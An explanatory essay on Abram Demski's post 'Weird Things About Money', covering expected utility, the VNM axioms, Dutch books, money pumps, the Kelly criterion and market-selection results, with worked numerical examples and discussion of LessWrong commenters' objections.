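# Abram Demski's "Weird Things About Money" and the limits of utility theory

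## What does the post claim, and what does utility theory say about money?

On 3 October 2020 Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, posted *Weird Things About Money* to LessWrong, a forum for writing about reasoning and decisions. The post is about how a rational agent should value money. It takes about six minutes to read (GreaterWrong, 2020) and is written as nested notes, with counterpoints indented under claims and often further counterpoints under those. Demski withdraws some claims a few lines after making them, and in the comments he described the post as "me reasoning out some of the details for myself".

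The notes fall under two headings, one of which is "Money wants to be linear, but wants even more to be logarithmic." Standard arguments about rational choice seem to require an agent to value every extra dollar equally, so that $2,000 is worth exactly twice as much as $1,000. According to the theory of repeated betting, an agent should instead act as if money's value grew with its logarithm, so that every doubling adds the same amount of value. Demski thinks the case for the logarithm is stronger.

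The other heading is "Money wants to go negative, but can't." People treat debt as negative money, but a creditor can't be sure of collecting from a debtor who goes bankrupt, dies or disappears. Demski observes that the arguments for linear value tend to assume an agent who can always pay, while the betting theory assumes a finite bankroll, the money a bettor has available to lose.

### Expected utility and aversion to risk

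Decision theorists give each outcome a number, its utility, which measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to the theory, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to explain the usual way of assigning utilities. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. They are offered a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and the probability is adjusted until they are indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If the probability of Cardiff is then 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1,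 or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5, and both scales describe the same preferences.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences fit such a scale. Their four conditions, the VNM axioms, concern preferences between gambles. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two gambles. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuity means that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is as good as B. Independence means that if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble between A and some third option C is at least as good as a gamble between B and C with the same probabilities. An agent who meets all four conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

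The theorem does not specify the utility function. Its four conditions don't mention money, so utility need not rise linearly with it. Suppose someone with $1,000 is indifferent between keeping it and flipping a coin that leaves them with either $500 or $2,000. For this person, the utility of $1,000 is halfway between the utilities of $500 and $2,000, although the halfway point in dollars is $1,250. They would choose a certain $1,001 over the flip, and this would not violate any of the four conditions.

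Economists call a utility function of this shape concave. The curve flattens as wealth rises, so a loss takes away more utility than an equal gain adds. This makes the agent risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payout. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the best-known concave utility function, the logarithm, in 1738. As Ben Lynn explains in *Daniel Bernoulli’s Utility*, Bernoulli assumed that a small gain adds utility in proportion to its size and in inverse proportion to the wealth the agent already has. Adding up such gains produces the logarithm.

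A fair coin flip for $100 shows how this works. An agent with logarithmic utility and $1,000 will end up with $1,100 or $900. Averaging the logarithms of these amounts and converting back to dollars gives the square root of 1,100 × 900, so the agent values the flip the same as having about $995 for certain. It would therefore pay about $5 to avoid the flip. With $100,000, the same agent would pay about 5 cents. This is Demski's point that logarithmic bettors come closer to valuing money linearly as they get richer, and it holds when the size of the stake is fixed. If the stake rises to $10,000, again a tenth of the agent's wealth, the agent with $100,000 would pay about $500 to avoid the flip. Such an agent also stakes the same fraction of its wealth on a given favourable bet however rich it is, so if the right stake is $200 with $1,000, it is $20,000 with $100,000.

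Differences in wealth give people a reason to trade risks. In one of Bernoulli's examples, which Lynn works through, a merchant named Caius expects goods worth 10,000 rubles by sea and faces a 5% chance of losing them. Insurance costs 800 rubles, while the average loss is 500. If both parties have logarithmic utility, Caius should buy if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and an insurer should sell if it has at least about 14,243. Demski's notes at one point describe such sales as a way to "exploit" risk-averse agents. A commenter objected to the word because the premium buys stability and nobody can extract it without limit. The objection seems right, since Caius is better off insured according to his own utility function.

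Demski overstates how permissive the axioms are. According to the post, they rule out only extreme attitudes to risk, where an agent values a gamble between A and B outside the range from A to B. But the independence axiom also rules out some agents whose valuations stay inside that range. For example, an agent might value each gamble at the midpoint between its worst outcome and its average. This agent prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, which it values at $25. If either option pays out only when a separate coin lands heads, the agent values the $40 option at $10 and the $100 option at $12.50. Its preference reverses, which independence forbids. The axioms allow only the kind of risk aversion that comes from rescaling money.

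Rescaling may not account for how people behave, either. Another commenter cited a paper by the economist Matthew Rabin, *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*. Suppose a risk-averse person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 at every level of wealth below $350,000. Rabin showed that if the shape of their utility function is the only reason, then at $340,000 they must also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670, which hardly anyone would do. An agent with logarithmic utility avoids this result because it refuses the small bet only when its wealth is below $2,100. Commenters attributed some of the ordinary refusals to the bother of betting, and Demski agreed that ignoring trivial gains could be a sensible use of attention. That is a reasonable defence of the people who refuse, but it attributes their refusals to something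 other than a concave utility function.

### Dutch books and money pumps

If the axioms don't determine how an agent values money, the pressure to value it linearly must come from elsewhere. Demski finds it in two kinds of argument that an agent is irrational, both based on showing how it would lose money.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose someone is 60% confident of rain tomorrow and 50% confident of no rain. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. If they buy both, they spend $1.10 and collect exactly $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and gives the general theorem that whenever betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side.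 The standard conclusion is that degrees of belief should obey those rules.

The argument works only if the agent accepts any bet that is fair by its own probabilities, which is already an assumption about how the agent values money. A logarithmic agent turns down fair bets, as the $100 coin flip showed. The encyclopedia entry describes one version that states the assumption openly, in which the only thing at stake is money "valued linearly".

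A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it where it began but poorer. The Stanford Encyclopedia's decision theory entry uses one to defend transitivity. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, it will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to swap C for A. It now has A again but less money, and the cycle can be repeated. The agent only has to prefer more money to less, so its utility doesn't have to be linear in money.

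Getting from money pumps to linear value takes a further step, for which the post points to Stuart Armstrong's summary of the case for applying the VNM axioms directly to real money. Pooling risks shows part of that case's appeal. Suppose that 10,000 people with logarithmic utility and $1,000 each face separate coin flips to win or lose $100, and that a trader takes over every flip for a $5 fee. The trader collects $50,000 in fees, while the flips' combined result typically differs from zero by about $10,000, so a loss is extremely unlikely. Competition among such traders would push the fee towards zero, and the price of a gamble would approach its average payout.

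But this works only if the flips are separate. If all 10,000 depend on one coin, the trader loses $950,000 half the time. A commenter said more generally that the argument seems to need risks that are small relative to the whole market and nearly independent of it, and very many traders who value small sums linearly. Demski agreed that the arguments were weak. Even where they succeed, they show what a gamble would sell for, not how much each person must value a dollar.

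### The Kelly bet

The case for the logarithm starts from repeated bets. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips about coming results over an unreliable wire and bets on them at even money. Staking everything each time gives the highest average wealth, but if the game goes on forever, the gambler goes broke with probability one, because a tip is eventually wrong. Kelly instead asked what fixed fraction of wealth the gambler should bet each time to make it grow fastest in the long run.

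Let the fraction be f and the probability of winning p. At net odds b, each dollar staked earns b dollars of profit on a win and vanishes on a loss. One round therefore multiplies wealth by 1 + bf or by 1 − f. Over many rounds the multipliers multiply, so their logarithms add, and by the law of large numbers the average logarithm per round settles at its expected value:

g(f) = p log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

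To find the maximum, set the derivative to zero:

pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f)

Cross-multiplying gives pb − pbf = (1 − p) + (1 − p)bf. The two terms in f add up to bf, which leaves

f = (bp − (1 − p))/b

The function g is concave, so this is a maximum. If the formula gives a negative number, the best stake is zero. The numerator is the average profit per dollar staked, which gamblers call the edge. Lynn's *The Kelly Criterion* sums up the rule as edge divided by odds and compares two bets that each have an edge of 20 cents. The bettor should stake 20% of wealth on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, at even money, but only 4% on a loaded die that shows a six 20% of the time, at 5 to 1.

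Few people find Kelly's rule by instinct. Lynn describes an experiment by Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey, who gave $25 each to 61 people with financial or quantitative training and let them bet for half an hour on a coin with a 60% chance of heads, with winnings capped at $250. By Lynn's account, about 95% should have reached the cap using Kelly's rule, but only 21% did, and 28% went bust.

Demski's example is an investment with a 50% chance of tripling the stake and a 50% chance of losing all of it. Tripling means a net gain of 2 for every 1 staked, so b = 2, p = 1/2 and the Kelly fraction is (1 − 1/2)/2, or 1/4. An expected-money bettor, whose utility is linear in money, stakes everything because each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average. The table shows wealth after ten rounds as a multiple of the starting sum, with two other stakes for comparison.

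| Share of wealth staked each round | Average over all outcomes | After five wins and five losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 25% (Kelly) | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 9.3 | 1.0 |
| 100% (expected money) | 57.7 | 0 |

The 57.7 in the bottom row comes entirely from one sequence, ten wins in a row, which has a probability of 1/1024 and leaves the all-in bettor with 59,049 times the starting money. Every other sequence leaves nothing. The Kelly bettor multiplies wealth by 1.5 after a win and by 0.75 after a loss. This is still risky, since anyone who wins fewer than five rounds finishes below the starting sum, which happens 38% of the time, but the Kelly bettor always has something left to stake. Betting half of one's wealth is too much. The average is almost three times Kelly's, but a win and a loss cancel exactly, so the typical bettor ends with the starting sum.

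Kelly wrote that the logarithm appears because it is the quantity that adds up over repeated bets. He did not claim that gamblers' enjoyment of money is logarithmic. He imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but never reinvest his winnings, and said this gambler should maximize his average return. Kelly's argument therefore depends on compounding, whereas the money-pump arguments are about whether an agent's choices are consistent, regardless of how many rounds remain.

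The two recommendations differ on the triple-or-nothing bet, but a Kelly bettor violates none of the VNM axioms, since maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth is one way of maximizing expected utility. Demski sees that this removes the formal contradiction but is still uneasy. Many people accept expected utility because of money-pump arguments. Applied to money, those arguments seem to imply that its value should be linear, and a bettor who acts on this round after round will almost surely go broke. If the arguments fail for money, Demski asks, "why would they apply to utility any better?"

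## Do Kelly bettors end up with the money, and is that a reason to join them?

In *Weird Things About Money*, Demski first suggests that markets should weed out risk aversion, because insurance premiums move money from risk-averse agents to agents who value it linearly. A few lines later he withdraws this, citing a theorem that Kelly bettors come to dominate a diverse market. The theorem concerns long-run growth, so it is compatible with the insurers' profit, which concerns average wealth.

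Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility has $1,000 and faces a 10% chance of losing $500. The average loss is $50. The agent values this position the same as having about $933 for certain, so it would pay up to $67 to remove the risk. An insurer with logarithmic utility and $100,000 would take on the risk for as little as $50.11. As with Caius and his insurer, both gain at any price in between.

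At a price of $60, the insurer gains $10 on average and the buyer loses $10. But suppose the buyer faces the same risk every year, with the loss and the premium both proportional to its wealth. With insurance, it keeps 94% of its wealth each year. Without insurance, it keeps 95% on average, but over many years it typically keeps only 93.3% per year. So buying insurance typically leaves the buyer richer in the long run, even though the insurer profits.

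### What the growth theorem proves

Kelly compared gamblers who each stake a fixed fraction of their wealth in a game that never ends. With probability one, a gambler who stakes Kelly's fraction eventually gets ahead of any gambler who stakes a different one, and stays ahead. Kelly left open whether a gambler who varied the stake could do better. Breiman answered this in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) for independent repetitions of the same favourable game. He proved that, whatever the rival does, the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's converges to a finite limit with probability one, and that the average of this limit is at most 1. The limit is zero if the rival's expected logarithmic growth falls short of the Kelly bettor's by amounts that add up to infinity. *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (1988)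 extends the long-run result to markets with any distribution of returns, for an investor who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth at each stage given what is known so far.

In Demski's triple-or-nothing investment, the ratio between two bettors' wealth can have a constant average and still shrink toward zero. Suppose one bettor stakes half of their wealth each round and a Kelly bettor stakes a quarter. The half-bettor's wealth divided by the Kelly bettor's is multiplied by 4/3 after a win and by 2/3 after a loss, so its average stays at 1. But a win and a loss together multiply it by 8/9, so after 50 wins and 50 losses the Kelly bettor has 361 times as much money. The half-bettor is ahead with probability 38% after ten rounds and 4% after a hundred.

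A bettor "dominates" if, with probability one, they hold nearly all of the two bettors' combined money once play has gone on long enough. The theorem does not imply that the Kelly bettor will have more money on average, or be ahead by any particular date.

Kelly's rule can be a poor choice for someone with a deadline. Breiman worked out how to maximize the chance of reaching a fixed sum in a fixed number of plays, and the best strategy differs from Kelly's. Suppose a gambler with $75 needs $100 after two tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, at even money. Betting $25 on heads, and then the remaining $50 if the first bet loses, gives an 84% chance of success. Kelly's rule, which bets 20% of the gambler's current money each time, has only a 36% chance because both bets must win. Breiman thought Kelly's rule was still a good approximation when many plays remain.

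### Many bettors or many rounds

Commenters on the 2020 post disputed even the long-run claim. One imagined equal numbers of all-in bettors and Kelly bettors, who each start with $1 and have a 75% chance of doubling whatever they stake, independently of the others. After t rounds, the expected wealth of an all-in bettor is 1.5^t dollars, while that of a Kelly bettor, who stakes half each time, is 1.25^t. With enough bettors, each group's average wealth will be close to its expected value, so the all-in group will have more money at any date chosen in advance.

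With 1,000 bettors in each group, about 56 all-in bettors survive ten rounds. They hold $1,024 each, or about $58,000 together, against about $9,300 for the whole Kelly group. But the expected number of survivors falls to one after 24 rounds. Keeping it at one for 48 rounds would take a million bettors, and for 96 rounds a trillion. The commenter argued that the result depends on which quantity grows first. The Kelly group wins if the number of bettors is fixed and the rounds continue, while the all-in group wins if the number of rounds is fixed and more bettors join. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either order, but for all-in bettors to keep surviving, their number has to grow exponentially with the number of rounds, which would be possible in few real markets.

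Another commenter replied that the usual derivation has everyone betting on the same events, such as one horse race or one stock market. If people's luck is independent, they can trade risks. A Kelly bettor who could buy small shares in a thousand independent bets would invest almost everything, because a diversified portfolio rarely does badly. Their wealth would grow at nearly the all-in group's average rate, with hardly any danger of ruin. The first commenter accepted this and narrowed the claim to bettors who can't trade. If many markets are cut off from one another, Kelly bettors will end up owning most of them, but the few where all-in bettors got lucky may contain most of the money.

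### When traders set the prices

Kelly and Breiman assumed that a gambler's bets do not change the odds. In a market, prices depend on what everyone stakes, and economists have asked which traders survive. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, restates a 1992 result by Lawrence Blume and David Easley. If all traders save the same share of their wealth, those who maximize the expected logarithm eventually hold all the wealth. This is close to what Demski claimed.

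The result changes when traders also choose how much to save. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied complete markets, in which traders can buy a security for every possible future event. They found that survival in such markets depends only on how patient traders are and how accurate their beliefs are. In a conference paper, *The Market Organism* (2006), they put this into an index for traders with fixed beliefs:

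survival index = log β − D

Here β is the discount factor, the weight a trader gives to consumption next period relative to consumption now. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. If event s has true probability p(s) and the trader assigns it probability q(s), then D is the sum over all events of p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)). Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning their consumption goes to zero.

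Suppose a fair coin decides each period's payoffs. Ann knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95, while Bob thinks heads has a probability of 60% and has a discount factor of 0.97. Ann's index is −0.0513. Bob's mistake lowers his index by 0.0204, but his patience more than offsets this, so his index is −0.0509. He ends up with nearly everything despite being wrong about the coin.

Attitudes to risk do not appear in the index. In a complete market, the ratio of two traders' marginal utilities (the value each places on one more unit of consumption) changes over time only because of differences in their discount factors and beliefs. If these are the same, the ratio never changes, so neither trader can drive the other's consumption to zero. Risk aversion affects how much each consumes at a given ratio, but it doesn't make the ratio change over time.

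This result does not apply to the expected-money bettor, because Blume and Easley assume that every trader has strictly concave utility and that marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. Such a trader never stakes everything. The theorem does undermine the idea that markets select for logarithmic utility in particular, since a trader much more cautious than a Kelly bettor can survive alongside a logarithmic one if they are equally patient and well informed.

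It also requires that the economy's total resources not grow too quickly, and its conclusions can fail in incomplete markets, where traders cannot insure against everything. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a case in which optimists push up the price of an asset. Traders with correct beliefs sensibly respond by consuming more now and saving less, and so they disappear from the market. According to the same survey, Sandroni found that logarithmic traders with correct beliefs still have an advantage in incomplete markets. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's more general theorems, which covers traders who learn and differ in patience. Whether Kelly bettors take over therefore depends on the kind of market and who else is trading.

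### Demski changes his mind

Even where Kelly bettors end up with the money, an agent with other goals may have no reason to copy them. In 2021 another LessWrong writer argued that Kelly betting was about repeated bets rather than logarithmic utility. Demski replied that any good argument for Kelly had to assume logarithmic utility somewhere. While writing the reply, he concluded that the arguments for Kelly were weaker than he had thought, including some that had persuaded him in 2020.

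He started with the idea that repetition itself makes all-in betting a mistake. Let x be the starting wealth, and let S₁ and S₂ be the factors by which two independent bets multiply it. Average final wealth is then

E[S₁S₂x] = E[S₁] · E[S₂] · x

An expected-money bettor maximizes the expected final amount by maximizing each round's expected growth factor separately, and so bets everything each round, whether there are one, two or a hundred. The average already includes the sequences in which the bettor goes broke. Demski concluded that someone who dislikes this behaviour over a hundred rounds doesn't have linear utility, and shouldn't use it for a single round either.

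Another common argument is that Kelly's rule does best in typical outcomes. Demski imagined starting with $100 and staking half on each of 100 triple-or-nothing coin flips. The most likely result, exactly 50 wins, leaves the bettor with $100 and no gain. But 51 wins leave $400 and 49 leave $25, and each is almost as likely as an even split. Those two amounts average $212.50. As the flips continue, the proportion of wins approaches one half, but small departures from it still make large differences in money.

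Planning for the median outcome avoids picking out one exact number of wins, but Demski thought it a terrible general policy. The median doesn't depend on how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. If there is an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster, planning for the 2nd-percentile outcome makes every option look equally bad, however much they differ otherwise. Anyone who prefers more money to less would choose a strategy that did best at every percentile. But Kelly's rule does that only in the limit, because at any finite date the all-in bettor does better in the luckiest sequence.

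The argument is stronger if the utility of money has a ceiling. As a commenter on *Weird Things About Money* pointed out, the rare jackpots then can't outweigh the near-certainty of ruin. This is a reason not to bet everything, though the commenter doubted that it leads to exactly Kelly's rule.

### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters has developed a more ambitious version of the case for repeated bets. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) consider a fair coin that raises wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. Average wealth grows by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 0.9, so someone who keeps everything in the gamble will almost surely lose nearly all of it eventually. Peters and Gell-Mann argue that averaging over possible outcomes makes sense for a large group that shares its winnings, but that an individual,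 who lives through only one sequence of tosses, should care about growth over time.

They therefore look for a quantity whose average over possible outcomes equals its average over a long period, which they call an ergodic observable. If each round adds or subtracts a sum that doesn't depend on current wealth, the change in dollars has this property, and maximizing it gives the same advice as linear utility. If each round multiplies wealth, the change in the logarithm of wealth does, and maximizing that gives the Kelly rule. In the coin example, that means keeping only a quarter of one's wealth in the gamble.

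Demski admired this as a real alternative to standard decision theory, but he thought it assumed what it was supposed to prove, because measuring growth as a ratio instead of a difference already amounts to taking the logarithm. He had not seen a proof that the ergodic observable is unique, and he worried that some problems might have no such observable. He also didn't see how to turn a single decision into an endless series of similar ones. Peters and Gell-Mann can answer part of this, since in their theory the way wealth changes, not the analyst's taste, determines whether to use differences or ratios. But this only identifies which average an individual will experience in the long run, and doesn't explain why an agent who values rare, enormous gains should ignore them. Peters and Gell-Mann also say that their methods have little to offer for a bet with nothing after it.

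### Other utility functions do not turn into the logarithm

In 2020 Demski also hoped that many different goals might lead to nearly logarithmic behaviour when enough bets lie ahead. Future bets can change what money is worth now. Suppose someone needs $5 for a bus and cares about nothing else. Having $2.50 is useless unless somebody is about to offer a double-or-nothing coin flip, which makes it worth half as much as the full fare. If a long series of bets made most utility functions nearly logarithmic in this way, agents with different aims would all have a reason to use Kelly's rule.

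A result by the economist Jan Mossin rules this out. For logarithmic utility and a family of power functions, an agent facing a series of independent bets should treat each one as if it were the last. For example, the square root of a product is the product of the square roots, so the algebra that showed why the expected-money bettor stays all-in also applies to square-root utility. The table gives the best stakes for four utility functions in the triple-or-nothing game, where w is wealth.

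| Utility | Share of wealth staked each round | $1 after 50 wins and 50 losses |
|---|---|---|
| −1/w | 12% | $81 |
| log w | 25% | $361 |
| √w | 50% | $1 |
| w | 100% | $0 |

None of these agents bets closer to 25% as the number of rounds grows. The square-root agent is the half-bettor who falls further and further behind the Kelly bettor. It satisfies the VNM axioms, and in expected utility it gains more from the lucky sequences than it loses from the typical ones.

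Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, reach a similar conclusion from information theory. They analyse single bets and short series, where nobody can count on the law of large numbers. Suppose a gambler spreads all their money over the horses in a race. The odds imply a probability Q for each horse, and the true probability is P. The best share to put on each horse is proportional to

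P^η · Q^(1−η)

where η depends on the gambler's attitude to risk. At η = 1 this is Kelly's rule. At η = 0 the gambler simply copies the odds and always gets the same money back. For two horses with true chances of 60% and 40% at even odds, Kelly's rule multiplies wealth by 1.2 or 0.8. With η = 1/2, which suits the utility function −1/w, the multipliers are about 1.10 and 0.90. Arcos and colleagues connect this to an objection by the economist Paul Samuelson, who argued that no single strategy can maximize every utility function. Their formula allows for short games, but the gambler still has to supply η.

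### Speed and rivalry

Some goals, such as reaching a large sum as quickly as possible, lead to Kelly's rule without logarithmic utility. Breiman proved that, apart from some special cases, no strategy needs fewer rounds on average as the target grows without limit. He also proved that, for any target, Kelly's rule takes at most a fixed number of rounds longer than the best alternative. An agent whose utility falls steadily with each round of waiting would still follow Kelly's rule if the target were far enough away. This is an exception to Demski's thesis, although few people have such a goal.

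Demski himself accepted an argument from rivalry. People enjoy being richer than those around them, and he believed that a Kelly bettor is ahead of any given rival at least half the time, because Kelly's rule maximizes median wealth. Over a limited number of rounds, both claims about Kelly's rule can be false. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets pay even money. For a single toss, Kelly's rule stakes 20% of the bettor's wealth on heads. A rival who stakes 21% is ahead whenever the coin lands heads, which is 60% of the time. The median outcome is also a win, so staking everything maximizes median wealth.

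Robert Bell and Thomas Cover proved a version in 1980 that holds for any number of rounds, but it requires a lottery before play begins. The Kelly bettor makes a fair exchange of the bankroll for a random amount, equally likely to be anything from zero to twice as much. Let R be the rival's final wealth divided by what Kelly's rule would have produced without the lottery. The rival finishes ahead only if the lottery multiplied the Kelly bettor's money by less than R, and the probability of that is at most R/2. Since R is at most 1 on average, as Breiman's work implies, the rival finishes ahead at most half the time. Demski also looked briefly at an evolutionary model by Andrew Lo, Allen Orr and Ruixun Zhang, and read it as showing that Kelly's rule wins only sometimes.

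A later reply to Demski tried to derive Kelly's rule from utility that is linear in money. Its author compared groups of bettors by their total winnings, letting the number of rounds go to infinity before the number of bettors. The Kelly group then wins more, for the reason given in the 2020 comments. The author acknowledged that reversing the order favors all-in betting again. The argument doesn't assume logarithmic utility, but it needs some other reason to let the number of rounds go to infinity first.

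The writer Demski was answering mainly wanted to help people who don't know their own utility function, and was less interested in proving the rule. Most people can say they want to keep betting without risking ruin, and thinking about repeated bets helps them see what that requires. Demski largely agreed with this use of the arguments. People find all-in betting absurd and Kelly's stakes reasonable, which is evidence that their utility is closer to a logarithm than to a straight line. He still considered Kelly's rule a decent rule of thumb, because research on income and well-being also suggests that money has roughly logarithmic value for humans.

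## If these arguments do not settle the value of money, do they settle anything else?

Demski became less enthusiastic about Kelly betting, but his question about utility remained. If arguments about losing money can't make people value money linearly, why should anyone trust them to show that a rational agent maximizes expected utility? Stuart Armstrong set out those arguments in a series of LessWrong posts in 2009.

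### Armstrong's case for valuing money linearly

Armstrong (2009), in *Money pumping*, separates strong pumps from weak ones. A strong pump returns the agent to where it began, minus some money, so a trader can repeat it at once. It works on agents with intransitive preferences. A weak pump leaves the agent where it would have been without trading, minus some money. Because a lottery may pay out along the way, the trader has to wait for another opportunity to repeat it. Armstrong proved that if an agent satisfies the other axioms, a weak pump works on it exactly when the agent violates independence.

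The agent described earlier, which values each gamble at the midpoint between its worst outcome and its average, can make trades that leave it worse off however the coins land. Suppose it holds a ticket that pays $40 if a coin lands heads, which it values at $10. It values a ticket that pays $100 if that coin and a second one both land heads at $12.50, so it will pay $1 to swap. If the first coin lands heads, the new ticket has an even chance of paying $100 or nothing. The agent values that at $25, so it will pay another $1 to swap back to the $40, and it ends up with $38 instead of $40. If the first coin lands tails, both tickets are worthless and it has lost $1.

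Armstrong made a similar argument for linear money. Suppose one contract pays ¥20,000 if a coin lands heads, and another pays ¥20,000 if it lands tails. Together they pay ¥20,000 however the coin lands. By symmetry they should have the same price, so each should cost ¥10,000, its average payout. Someone who values a contract at less or more than this can still sell or buy it at that price. Armstrong concluded that utility should be linear for small, freely traded amounts.

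The symmetry disappears when money is scarcer in one outcome than the other. A commenter gave the example of a contract that pays if the summer is sunny, in a world where sunshine makes everyone richer. Suppose sun and rain are equally likely, everyone has logarithmic utility, and each person will have $2,000 after a sunny summer and $1,000 after a wet one. An extra dollar is worth twice as much to them after a wet summer. A contract that pays $1 for sun will sell for about 33 cents and one that pays $1 for rain for about 67 cents, although each pays 50 cents on average.

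Armstrong also claimed that a trader could money-pump any agent whose utility was not linear in money by trading such contracts singly and in pairs. A commenter checked this for an agent with logarithmic utility and £10. The agent pays £1 for two contracts that together pay £1 for certain. It will sell one for 51.2p, because the sale leaves its wealth dependent on the coin, and then sell the other for 48.8p to remove that risk. It ends with the £10 it started with, and Armstrong retracted the claim.

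Another of Armstrong's arguments doesn't use pumps. In *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, he considers an agent who will face many independent gambles and cares about their combined result. An even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 gains $5 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far results typically fall from the average) of $105. Over 10,000 such bets, the average total gain is $50,000 and the standard deviation is only $10,500. An agent who doesn't love risk, and who treats a nearly certain sum as nearly as good as a certain one, should accept almost all of them.

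This works because the gains and losses add up. When bets compound, the spread can grow faster than the average. For a bettor who stakes everything on Demski's triple-or-nothing investment, the standard deviation after ten rounds is 32 times the average. Armstrong's theorem also takes a utility function as given. If that function is the logarithm of wealth, the results of compounding bets add up again, and the theorem supports maximizing the expected logarithm. So the theorem can support either side, depending on the agent's utility function.

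Armstrong had considered linear money about as important as independence. If he was right, anyone who finds the arguments for linear money weak, as Demski does, has a reason to doubt independence too.

But the two cases aren't equally strong. The midpoint agent accepts trades that lose it money however the coins land. The logarithmic agent only declines some bets with a positive average payoff, and no series of trades drains its £10. Money-pump arguments never required agents to value money linearly, so their failure to establish linear value is no evidence against them.

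These arguments have another limit, which Armstrong acknowledged. *In conclusion* (2009), the last post in his series, recommends expected utility for nearly all decisions but exempts enormous gambles that an agent will face only once. Nobody can money-pump the agent on such a gamble, and there are too few of them to average out. For these gambles, Armstrong preferred to penalize very large standard deviations and regarded expected utility as one choice among others.

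### Utility as whatever makes the arguments work

Demski answers that the arguments apply to utility, because utility is *defined* as the quantity they work for. A Kelly bettor's preferences satisfy the VNM axioms, so there must be some rescaling of money whose average the bettor maximizes. That rescaling is the logarithm, and decision theorists call the rescaled quantity utility. Demski therefore considers rescaling money with a logarithm a success for the theory.

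This explains why Kelly betting doesn't conflict with expected utility, but not why an agent should satisfy the axioms. Without independence, there may be no such rescaling. The example of the midpoint agent showed that independence rules out more than valuations outside a gamble's range. It also rules out the preferences that most people have in a pair of choices the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

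| Option | €5 million | €1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Most people choose A over B, and D over C. Let U(5), U(1) and U(0) be the utilities of the three prizes. Preferring A to B means that U(1) is greater than 0.10 U(5) + 0.89 U(1) + 0.01 U(0). Subtracting 0.89 U(1) from both sides gives

0.11 U(1) > 0.10 U(5) + 0.01 U(0)

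Preferring D to C means that 0.10 U(5) + 0.90 U(0) is greater than 0.11 U(1) + 0.89 U(0). Subtracting 0.89 U(0) from both sides leaves 0.10 U(5) + 0.01 U(0) greater than 0.11 U(1), which reverses the earlier inequality. No utility function satisfies both. Yet someone with these preferences might give B a cash value of €900,000, C €50,000 and D €200,000, all well within the range of the prizes. An agent with logarithmic utility and more than about ten cents of wealth chooses B and D.

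Some defenders of independence say that winning nothing feels worse after turning down a certain million. On this view, "nothing" in B and "nothing" in D are different outcomes, so the choices are consistent. A LessWrong commenter proposed a version that removes the regret, in which the money goes to a charity and the chooser never learns the result. But in general, if people may redescribe outcomes freely, almost any pattern of choices can satisfy the axioms.

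### Running the argument again

A commenter on the 2020 post found Demski's answer suspicious for a similar reason. If the argument for Kelly betting persuades someone to adopt logarithmic utility, somebody could then offer them bets that compound in *utility* instead of money, and the same argument would support maximizing the logarithm of utility.

For example, if we measure utility in doublings above $1, then $1,024 is worth 10 units. Suppose Demski's triple-or-nothing investment is offered in these units. Staking all 10 gives an even chance of 30 units (about $1.07 billion) or zero units ($1). The average is 15 units, so an agent with logarithmic utility stakes everything in every round and almost surely ends up with $1. An agent who stakes a quarter of its units each time almost surely gets ahead and stays ahead, for the same reason that a Kelly bettor outgrows an all-in bettor. If long-run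 success revealed an agent's true utility function, that function would change with the bets on offer.

Demski agreed. In practice, nobody could keep offering such bets, since a second win would require a prize of about 10²⁷ dollars, but the objection is about principle. It succeeds against the idea that long-run growth determines what an agent should value, but it doesn't affect the VNM theorem. An agent who accepts the bets in utility has consistent preferences and is willing to accept the near-certainty of ending with $1 for the rare enormous win. This fits well with Demski's 2021 position that arguments for Kelly betting assume logarithmic utility somewhere.

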